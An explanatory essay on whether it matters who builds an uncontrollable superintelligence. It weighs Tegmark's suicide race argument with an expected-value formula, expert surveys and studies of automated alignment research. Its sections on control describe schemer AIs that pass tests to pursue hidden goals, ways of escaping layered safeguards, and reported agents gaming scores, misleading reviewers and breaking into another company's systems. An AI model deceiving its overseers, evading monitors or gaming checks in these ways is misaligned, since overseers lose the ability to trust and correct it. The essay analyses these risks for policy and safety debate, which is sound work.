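# The suicide race argument: does it matter who builds an AI that nobody can control?

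## What the argument says and where it comes from

The suicide race argument holds that if an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people arrives before anyone can control it, the developer who builds it loses along with everyone else, so it matters little which company or country that developer was. People mostly use the argument to reply to those who say that one side, usually their own, must build such an AI first. The phrase "suicide race" comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. Several other writers hold versions of the argument, some of which claim much more than others.

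### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. The step from AGI to superintelligence may be short. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, explains why with an argument from the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued that designing machines is itself a cognitive task, so a machine that outdoes people at all such tasks can design a better machine, which can then design an even better one. Engineers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

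People use both words loosely in public debate, so it helps to check what a speaker means. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary of it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the word to any system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which includes AGI as defined above.

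Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Control is the ability of people to direct, correct or stop the system. They may have that ability because the system is aligned and goes along with them, or because they have constrained it so that it can't do otherwise. A badly aligned program on a machine that its staff can unplug is still under control. Loss of control is the outcome in which no person or institution can direct, correct or stop the system any longer. (Tegmark uses "control" more narrowly, for constraint alone, and writes "alignment/control" when he means both.)

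Tegmark uses the extinction of the West African black rhino to explain why losing control of an AI could kill people. Humans wiped out the rhino without hating it, because they were smarter and had other plans for its habitat and horns. He thinks a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources, and that people could die as a side effect they couldn't predict.

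### Why anyone is racing

Companies race because the first AGI could bring its owner enormous wealth and power, as Tegmark grants, and because their investors want products. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors, but his own company adopted a wait of 14 days. Global News, in *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* (2026), linked the shorter wait to investor pressure and the need to keep pace.

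States have military and economic reasons to build powerful AI before their rivals do. Donald Trump said during his 2024 campaign that the US had to "take the lead over China" (quoted in Davies, *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*). Amodei has argued that a coalition of democracies should build powerful AI ahead of its adversaries.

According to the race argument, stopping would only let somebody worse build superintelligence first, because our rivals would keep going. The winner could be a company that takes more risks, or a government that would use superintelligence to dominate everyone else. Since we can't make them stop, the responsible course on this view is to stay ahead, even if going fast is dangerous, because the danger would be greater in their hands. "We" can be a country or a single laboratory that thinks itself more careful than its competitors.

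The reply is that this reasoning depends on the builder controlling the superintelligence, which won't happen if nobody can direct, correct or stop it. If the careful laboratory and the reckless government would both lose control, the laboratory would not protect anything by building it first.

### Arms race and suicide race

Tegmark set out this reply most fully in *The Hopium Wars*, an October 2024 essay against the coalition strategy. He distinguishes two kinds of race by how they end: in an arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser, while in a suicide race all parties lose heavily if any of them finishes. The competitors may be equally fast and equally hostile in both, so an observer can't tell from their behavior which kind of race it is.

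Tegmark needs one factual premise to put AI in the suicide category, which is that people are closer to building AGI than to working out how to align or control it. He says the date of AGI is irrelevant to his argument, and logically he is right, because only the order of the two events matters. An AGI built in 2045 would come too early if a working method of control arrived in 2060, but not if it arrived in 2040. So someone who thinks AGI is thirty years away can't dismiss the argument without also having a reason to think the research on control will be finished by then.

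When AGI arrives still matters somewhat, though, because a later arrival leaves more years for research on control. Tegmark relies on this when he says that waiting another couple of decades for a beneficial AGI would be worth it, with the benefits of controllable AI in the meantime.

He based the premise partly on his own knowledge of the field, in which his research group had worked since 2017. He pointed out that the leading companies spent much less on alignment and control than on making their systems more capable, and that many of their safety staff had resigned and complained about this. He thought most of the work that companies called alignment trained language models not to *say* bad things, rather than not to *want* them. He expected the first AGI to be a hybrid, a language model with long-term memory, databases and other software attached, for which research on control barely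 existed.

He also challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He argued that a company claiming to have a secret plan is lying, because if it loses the race, it would much rather its competitor's AGI were controlled than uncontrolled. This reasoning holds for a company that thinks it might lose, but a company that is confident of winning, or afraid that the plan would also help its rivals build faster, could have a plan and keep it secret. His other reasons describe the field as it stood in 2024, and better research could overturn them.

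Besides its factual premise, the argument relies on the value judgement that losing control would be very bad. Almost everybody shares that judgement, but Tegmark names the computer scientist Richard Sutton and the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon as people who see replacement by smarter machines as a worthy next stage of evolution, and so as a good end to the race. Tegmark responds that a handful of technologists shouldn't decide this for humanity, and that a global referendum would go against them.

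Tegmark borrows his practical conclusion from the film *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". One reader replied below the essay that the winning move is instead agreement. The reader has a point. The argument gives a player no selfish reason to race, but a single player who leaves does not stop the others from finishing, and in a suicide race one finisher is enough to ruin the player who left.

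The main objection concerns the word "people" in the premise. Tegmark writes as though humanity as a whole either has figured out control or hasn't. Amodei disagrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he's right, one company could figure out control before it builds superintelligence and another only afterward, so it would matter a lot which company builds it. Amodei runs one of the companies in the race and has an interest in this being true, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond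 his word, though not a reason to conclude that he's wrong.

### How the phrase spread, and what changed on the way

The argument is older than the phrase "suicide race." In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, wrote that people who fear someone will build a machine that seizes control of the world have two options. They can try to build a machine that seizes control earlier without destroying anything, or they can try to stop anyone from building such machines. She found it odd that the second option got so little attention.

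Tegmark brought his phrase to a wide readership with a TIME essay in April 2023. The Future of Life Institute had just called for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, and the loudest objection he heard was "But China!" He answered that the race to superintelligence is "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it.'" He asked whether losing control to Chinese minds was really scarier than losing control to alien digital minds that don't care about humans.

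He opened that essay with a survey in which, he wrote, half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Grace, who ran the survey, describes the result a bit more carefully in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, an essay for TIME (2023). She asked more than 550 researchers, and nearly half thought that high-level machine intelligence, if built, would have at least a 10% chance of impacts that were "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". With either wording, the number supports the suicide race argument less than its place at the start of his essay suggests. A 10% chance of ruin is a terrible gamble, but it leaves a 90% chance that somebody gains something from the race, and then it can matter who. The suicide race argument holds only if loss of control is so likely that there is hardly anything left to win.

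Grace's essay makes a weaker claim than Tegmark's, and one that is easier to defend. In a classic arms race, she writes, one party could at least in theory get ahead and win, whereas with AI the winner may be the AI itself, which "can make rushing the losing move". Whether it does depends on several things she lists:

- how much safety the parties buy by going slower
- how far one party's spending on safety protects the others
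- whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster
- how much the danger grows when more parties speed up
- how the others respond

She also distinguishes the racers' interests from everyone else's. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but the researchers and investors involved may care a great deal.

Grace illustrates this with a crowd on thin ice and riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully. Then one person reasons that sprinting might break the ice, but Bob might sprint anyway, and he can sprint more carefully than Bob. Some ways of crossing are safer than others, so Grace accepts that care can make a difference, but she objects to using a small difference in care to justify sprinting.

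By November 2024 Tegmark was making the claim without the "probably". He said at a technology conference in Lisbon that "whoever gets AGI first is going to lose control", according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*. He also told Davies, who interviewed him there, that after an extinction nobody would care who had been Chinese, French or American. He was more guarded in his essay from the month before, where he called it "highly unlikely" that anyone would find a way to keep control in time. The essay is the better source for testing the argument.

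Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the strongest version of the argument in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer "No", for two reasons. First, present techniques don't produce AIs that do what their operators intend, however good those intentions are: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." Second, they argue that even careful developers would fail, because everyone in the field falls so far short of the skill required. The operators at Chernobyl neglected their safety manuals, but they did have manuals, and physicists understood the reactor. AI engineers, in this account, have neither a comparable theory nor a manual, and they need to succeed without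 the trial and error by which people normally learn. In their view, the engineers have "almost no chance of success".

If that last estimate is right, the rest of the argument follows, because when every developer's chance is close to zero, the differences between their chances are too. But the estimate is of present skill, and someone who puts the best developer's chance at, say, one in three can accept the point about intentions and still reject the conclusion.

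Grace returned to the subject in April 2026 because she thought people kept making the same mistake. They see companies racing, hear them say so, and conclude that AI is a race somebody had better win. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* she imagines cities that are each trying to haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and how hard the other cities pull is no evidence of what is inside. The mistake is fairly easy to spot in a speech or a briefing paper, because the speaker or writer gives the rivals' speed as the only reason to go fast and never says what the winner would have at the end. The opposite mistake is to call the race suicidal just because it is reckless, without saying why the winner would lose control.

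### The argument in late 2026

Frontier systems, meaning the most capable current AI models, can't yet build their successors without people, but Amodei said on 30 November 2026 that they could become capable of it "in the near future". Global News also reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that his company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If it does, AGI arrived without the takeover that Tegmark had predicted in Lisbon, and superintelligence is a better choice for the race's finish line.

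These advances, together with warnings from inside the companies and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, brought the argument into mainstream politics. In September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Murphy had spoken of a "blind race to build a death machine first". On 2 December, Sanders demanded a ban on superintelligence in a Senate speech, which Phillips covered in *Call Me A Radical* (2026). The ban is still only a bill. It was in committee in both chambers in early November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and the Trump administration was committed to fewer regulatory barriers. The older argument also persists, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) still lists the fear that China will develop superintelligence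 first as a frequent objection to slowing down.

An official, company director or voter choosing between the two arguments can do so in steps. They first need to word the claim so that facts could count against it. Then they can estimate the chance that any developer keeps control, and how much that chance differs between developers. They also have to judge how good or bad the world would be if each developer controlled a superintelligence, and how much good or harm a lead could do before superintelligence arrives. Racing itself may change the odds, and so may rivals' willingness to stop. With even a rough figure for each of these, they can work out whether racing is worth it.

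## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

In September 2026 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots", as quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. The remark makes sense if the robots obey somebody, because each country's robots would then serve that country's ends, and an American senator can have good reasons to prefer American ones. If the robots obey nobody, they are American only because an American company made them, and that doesn't help the people they kill.

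Cruz has used the line about both kinds of robot. According to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, he said it on his podcast in 2025 after asking Elon Musk about killer robots "annihilating humanity". Such robots would presumably not be under the US government's control. Musk put the chance of annihilation at 20% within a decade, or "maybe 10 percent", and GovTech reported that Cruz thought the risk worth taking to beat China.

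When an interviewer pressed him in September 2026, though, Cruz talked about national defense. He said that the Chinese were setting no safety limits, and that if the government shut down the American AI industry, China would catch up in six months, pull far ahead and leave the US without the tools to defend itself. El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*, which reported this, also includes President Trump's answer from the same day, that the US would always have something to stop the robots with. Cruz has a point if Trump is right about that.

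### Three claims in one

People who oppose the race can be just as unclear. Mike Nellis, who founded and sold an AI company, replied to Cruz the next day that "maybe we shouldn't build killer robots at all". In *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*, Nellis (2026) worries mostly about AI that obeys and makes a few owners much richer and more powerful, even though his reply sounds like the suicide race argument. He calls a robot uprising a real possibility, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.

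The suicide race argument, as people use it in debate, contains three claims:

1. It makes no difference who builds a superintelligence.
2. It makes less difference who builds one than whether anyone can control it.
3. Nobody should race to build one.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. A critic can refute claim 1 by finding one way the builder matters. Claim 2 compares two quantities, so checking it requires at least rough estimates of both. Claim 3 is about what people should do, so checking it requires knowing what would happen if they did something else.

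Some writers hold all three claims, and the careful ones argue for them separately. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for claim 1 on the near-hopeless odds of any developer. Their call to stop also relies on a separate claim, made in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, that "It's not impossible to stop. It might not even be all that hard." Someone could accept everything they say about the odds and still doubt that claim about stopping.

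### What the builder's identity is worth

To compare how much it matters who builds a superintelligence with how much it matters whether anyone controls it, we need to put both on one scale. Suppose one of two developers, A and B, will build a superintelligence. Let pA be the chance that A would keep control of it, and pB the chance that B would. Let VA be how good the person weighing the argument thinks the world would be if A controlled a superintelligence, and VB how good they think it would be if B did. An American senator and a Chinese official can then use the same formula and fill in different values.

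Loss of control counts as 0. This only sets the scale's zero point, as the freezing point of water does for Celsius, so a judge who would rather lose control than live under B can still give VB a negative number.

If A builds the superintelligence, the expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances) is pA·VA + (1 − pA)·0, which is just pA·VA. If B builds it, the expected value is pB·VB. The difference between the two is what the builder's identity is worth. Subtracting pB·VA and adding it back splits the difference into two parts:

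pA·VA − pB·VB = (pA − pB)·VA + pB·(VA − VB)

The term (pA − pB)·VA comes from skill and care, and it is positive if A is more likely than B to keep control. The term pB·(VA − VB) comes from what the owners would do with a superintelligence that obeyed them.

Most arguments about who should win concern either the builder's skill and care or who owns the AI. Ted Cruz's complaint that the Chinese set no safety limits is about skill and care. So is the strategy of Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, who argues in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the US should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. Cruz was talking about owners when he said in June that "it matters enormously who wins". Townhall's *Ted Cruz* (2026) reports his reasons, which were that the winning country's values "will suffuse AI" and that Chinese AI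 would bring surveillance, propaganda and social control.

The formula multiplies that difference in values by pB, because an owner's values matter only if the AI does what the owner wants. A reader of *The Hopium Wars* made the same point in a comment, writing that the chance of a permanent dictatorship is the chance of one arising if people keep control, multiplied by the chance that they keep it. So two people can be equally afraid of what the Chinese government would do with a superintelligence and still disagree about how much it matters who wins, because they disagree about whether any government could control it.

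The skill part can also favor the developer with the worse intentions. Suppose the judge values A's rule at VA = 1 and B's at VB = 0.2, and A has a 5% chance of keeping control while B has a 30% chance. Then A's superintelligence is worth 0.05 and B's is worth 0.06, so the judge should slightly prefer that B builds it.

(The split between the two parts is partly a matter of bookkeeping. One could also write the difference as (pA − pB)·VB + pA·(VA − VB), which gives the parts different sizes and the same total. Only the total should decide anything.)

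### Trying it with numbers

If A and B differ only in their owners, each has the same chance p of keeping control. With the same illustrative values as before, VA = 1 and VB = 0.2, the builder's identity is then worth 0.8 times p. For comparison, the last column of the table shows how much the world would gain if A were the builder and its chance of keeping control rose from p to 1.

| Chance of control (p) | Worth of having A build it and not B | Gain from making A's control certain |
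| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.10 |

When the chance of control is 5%, having the better owner is worth as much as raising A's own chance of control to 9%. A modest improvement in safety research would therefore do as much good as winning the race, and a big one would do far more. At 90%, better control can add little, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about who the owner will be.

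So claim 2 is true when the chance of control is low and false when it is high. With these values, the two columns are equal when that chance is about 56%. If B is building, the builder's identity matters more than control once the chance exceeds 20%. This turning point is lower because making B's control certain would produce a world worth only 0.2. At 5%, claim 2 holds in both cases.

Musk's guess makes a good test, although it was about annihilation within ten years rather than the chance of losing control of a superintelligence once somebody has built one. Suppose it stands in for that chance, so p is 80%. The builder's identity is then worth 0.64, while making A's control certain would gain only 0.20. If Musk is right, Cruz was right that it matters a lot who wins. But the killer robots in their conversation belonged to the other 20%, in which it doesn't matter who wins, so they didn't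 support his point.

A judge who fills in the formula should make sure that p, the chance of control, and the two values describe the same machine. It is easy to make the builder's identity look enormously important by taking the values from a superintelligence that decides the fate of the world and p from ordinary software. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects to this mismatch in Amodei's case for a democratic lead. He accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks why we should assume that the US will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong.

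Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* complains that many people make two conflicting claims. They say that alignment isn't worth worrying about because AI is just another technology, and that there is no time to worry about it because the US has to win. A country that falls behind in a technology like electricity or cars can copy the leader and catch up. If AI is instead the kind of technology that a country must get first, it is also the kind whose alignment people should worry about most.

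This doesn't prove that p is low, because a very powerful machine could still be easy to control. But anyone who argues that the winner matters because the machine is so powerful has to explain why the winner would keep control of it.

### When it makes no difference at all

Claim 1 is much harder to establish than claim 2. It requires both developers' chances of control to be zero, because the owner's intentions matter if there is any chance of control. It also requires all the uncontrolled outcomes to be equally bad. The formula sets them all to 0, but an AI that escaped from A might leave some people alive where an AI that escaped from B would not. It would then matter who built the AI even if neither developer had any chance of controlling it. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out because they think an AI doesn't pick up its preferences from the people who happen to build it.

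The builder's identity can also be worth nothing for reasons unrelated to a suicide race. A and B may be equally skilled and equally well-meaning, or their differences may cancel out. With the values above, they would cancel out if B were exactly five times as likely as A to keep control.

Most people who say it doesn't matter who builds a superintelligence probably don't mean it this strictly. They mean that the difference is too small to care about. That may well be true, but they should say what it is small compared with. Suppose p is 1% for both developers, so that A's superintelligence is worth 0.01 and B's 0.002. The gap is only 0.008, but A's is worth five times as much as B's, as it would be at any other p they share. If one of them is certain to build it and nobody can change the chance of control, the judge should want it to be A, however small that chance is. The gap is negligible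 only if there is something better to do than help A win, such as improving the chance of control or keeping both of them from building it.

### Why nobody should race, if nobody should

Claim 3 therefore needs a premise that claims 1 and 2 don't supply, that not racing can change what happens. In the earlier example with a 5% chance of control, claim 2 is true by a wide margin. But if A accepts claim 2 and drops out, and B builds the superintelligence anyway, the expected value falls from 0.05 to 0.01. A has lost the small benefit of being the builder and gained nothing in return. If B stops as well, nobody builds superintelligence, and most people would put that outcome far above 0.05 on this scale.

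(The comparison is simplified, because it assumes that A's racing has no effect on anyone's chance of control.)

One reader raised this objection in a comment on Tegmark's essay, writing that if the US is highly confident China will pursue AGI whatever the US does, racing could be the best strategy even if an AI takeover is highly likely. Tegmark answered similar comments by saying that each government would stop its own companies out of self-interest, without a treaty, because neither wants to hand its power to a machine. Another reader replied that leaders may prefer some chance of losing control to a certain victory for the other side, and that they could regulate consumer products while secretly building AGI for their armies. Tegmark's answer works for a government that is sure it couldn't keep control, but a government that thinks it has a fair chance of keeping control could still decide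 to race.

Representative Greg Casar has a different version of the premise. In September he compared the AI race to driving at a cliff, where "if you win the race, you fall off the edge of the cliff". This comparison alone supports only the first two claims. But according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he also argued that an American pause would affect China. He said that Chinese companies train their models on American ones, so a pause would slow them too, and that it would show Beijing that Washington was serious about a verifiable treaty.

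Others think restraint works only if countries share it. Sanders, who was working with Casar on the bill to ban superintelligence, said that none of it "can just happen in the United States alone", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). In late November the Republican Representative Brian Fitzpatrick called for guardrails on AI but said the outcome would be obvious if American companies adopted them and China did not. CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* also reports that he wanted the US to unite its allies and press its adversaries to comply. Fitzpatrick and Cruz can agree about what China would do if the US stopped alone, but they differ over whether the US could get China to stop too.

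Convincing people that control is unlikely may not make them want to stop. Another comment on Tegmark's essay describes developers who expect to study a dangerous AI safely inside a sealed laboratory before deciding whether to release it. The more dangerous they think it is, the more urgently they will want a copy to examine before their enemies have one. They would change their minds only if somebody convinced them that the AI could escape.

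One can also argue for claim 3 without the other two. The essay *Please Don't Win the AI Race* grants that an American superintelligence would stay contained, docile and in the right hands, but still concludes from a geopolitical analysis that pushing to win the race would be a catastrophic blunder. Showing that control is easy would therefore not refute its argument.

### The mistake to look for

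The usual mistake is to treat proof of claim 2 as proof of claim 3. A speaker explains that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that this matters more than which country builds it, then concludes that the US must stop. Readers can spot the mistake by checking whether the speaker says what the other developers would do next. If not, the speaker has given a good reason to wish that nobody were racing, but not a reason for one side to quit.

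Supporters of the race make the reverse mistake. "AI is coming whether you like it or not," Cruz said in remarks quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*. "And so the question is, which nation wins the race?" His conclusion follows only if the winner stays in control of the AI, and the fact that AI is coming is no evidence that the winner will.

An official who hears either slogan can ask the speaker to restate it as a claim that could turn out to be wrong. Casar's line about the cliff might become "no American or Chinese developer has more than a 5% chance of controlling a superintelligence built in the next five years, and an American pause would delay the Chinese developers by at least a year". The numbers are invented, and Casar might choose others. Evidence of a working method of control would count against the first half of the claim, and evidence that Chinese companies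 can advance without American models would count against the second.

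## Estimating whether any developer could keep control

Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so we can't estimate p, the chance that a developer could keep control of one, by counting past cases. People who give a figure argue from how present systems work and what would change in stronger ones, or they ask experts who have made such arguments themselves. Because p assumes that somebody has built a superintelligence, someone who expects none before 2100 can still think that p is 5%.

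### Why control might fail

The case against control starts with how developers make these systems. Programmers write ordinary software as a list of instructions, but nearly all modern AI is a neural network, a set of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights bit by bit so that the network's outputs score better. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) infers that developers can usually get a system to achieve a goal if they can score success clearly, but can't reliably predict how it will pursue that goal or read its plans from the weights. Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and also works at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute.

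A score measures what a system does, and systems with different goals can do the same things in training. Suppose developers reward models for reporting their own mistakes. One model might learn to be honest, and another to report only the mistakes a checker could find. Both would score equally well until they made mistakes that no checker could find. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Yudkowsky and Soares also claim in their book that the goals a system gets from training will stop mattering once it can rewrite itself.

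More testing may not solve this problem. Testing a model that is too weak to escape can't show what it would do if it could, and a stronger model may notice that it is being tested. Researchers call an AI a schemer if it pretends to share its developers' goals so that it can pursue its own later. A competent schemer would pass the same tests as an aligned system, so developers can't tell from a pass which one they have.

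Engineers in other fields get around such problems by learning from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* that AI engineers won't have that chance. An escaped superintelligence would have reason to stop people from switching it off, and Aguirre expects it could work hundreds of times faster than they do. Its developer would have to get its goals right on the first attempt, using evidence from weaker systems and without being able to see the goals.

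Aguirre goes further and calls superintelligence "inherently uncontrollable", because people could neither understand nor predict it. That reason isn't enough on its own. Shareholders can't predict everything a good chief executive will do, but they can still fire one, because the executive isn't much cleverer than the courts and police who would enforce the decision. Aguirre's conclusion therefore depends on how wide the gap in ability is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a superintelligence could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Aguirre does think developers can control very capable tools that don't combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

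### Why control might hold

The claim that there is no second try assumes a jump from systems too weak to escape to one that nobody can stop. If capabilities grow in small steps, some systems will try to escape and fail, and developers can learn from those failures. Rendall and colleagues allow that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for societies to adapt, though they also describe how AIs that build better AIs could bring it on very fast. Slow growth helps less against schemers, because a schemer that expects to fail has a reason to wait. Developers would then have no failed attempts to learn from before it was too late.

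An escaped AI would also need to do things in the physical world. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that an AI's attempt to make a lethal virus would more likely fail than succeed, because the manufacturing is so delicate (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). If an AI needs humans for that kind of work, people still have a way to stop it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a smart enough AI could trick someone into doing the work, since many people already ask AIs which lab experiments to run.

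Developers could also combine several imperfect safeguards. Suppose a developer seals off the computer, has a second AI read the system's plans and requires staff to approve its actions, and each safeguard stops 80% of escape attempts. If they fail independently, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of attempts get past all three. If any attempt that gets past one also gets past the others, 20% succeed, and a superintelligence would look for such attempts. The risk also depends on whether the developer shuts the system down for good after its first attempt. If so, the system has a 0.8% chance of escaping at the lower failure rate, compared with about 55% if it gets a hundred independent tries.

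### Can AI do the safety research?

The most hopeful argument is that AI will help solve the problem it creates. Anthropic and its collaborators tested a modest version of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They had agents powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

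For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model with it, and got a score from three to five public tests. It then tried again with access to the other agents' results. A separate AI monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The researchers also discarded methods that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

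They scored each method by how much of the safety gap it closed:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score, depending on the failure. For example, raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a perfect score of 1 closes half the gap. These methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

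The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the people worked on. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human researchers averaged 20%. That contrast overstates the agents' lead, because Anthropic puts Claude's best method only 20% ahead of the best human one. The people also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison.

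In the experiment most relevant to superintelligence, a weaker model tried to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. But the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a common index. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and these agents also outperformed human researchers.

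The monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. Chen and colleagues think more skilled cheating could do more damage, for instance by tampering with the scoring. They worked only on failures that existing tests can measure, and they didn't check whether the improvements last when a model is then trained extensively on other tasks.

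*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps people align the next. An AI that schemes could sabotage the work. The researchers and their AIs could also fail to find a solution, but they would know this and could stop. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor AIs notice, so that the developer goes ahead in false confidence. One response, proposed in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is to have the AIs start with experiments that improve how the research is checked, such as ways of detecting scheming. That might work, but the success of Chen and colleagues' agents is weak evidence for it, because those agents could use tests to find out whether they were right.

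### What experts estimate

The largest survey that asked AI researchers to forecast the danger dates from late 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. They reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In one question, they asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Half the respondents said 5% or more. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

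Grace's group, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Smartmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or disempowerment, and their median answer was 10% and the mean 18%. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and they may be more or less worried than those who didn't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to join the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions came from a doomer's perspective.

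Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their worries, the answers were mostly about more immediate social harms, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This doesn't contradict the other surveys, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still name something else first. Estimates can also be less relevant than they sound. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but a loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

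In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which tracks its forecasters' accuracy over time, asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people. *Bloomberg*, in an article available in Greek on Insider.gr, calls the institute's polls the best attempt it knows of to estimate the risk. Its own answer to whether AI will kill everyone is "probably not", but it still finds the odds worryingly high.

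Some people at the leading companies are more pessimistic. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, said about 50%, without a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people chose to speak out, and many of them work on safety, so their views can't represent the whole industry. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks 10% within a decade is not unreasonable, but told the BBC that "nobody knows how to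 estimate it".

The companies' formal statements are less useful for estimating p. The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks* reports that Anthropic plans to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but a company has legal reasons to list even unlikely risks. It also reports that OpenAI launched a new model in September and said it had held back an even more powerful one. A company that can withhold a model still has some control over it, but that is little evidence that it could control a superintelligence.

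### From a forecast of extinction to p

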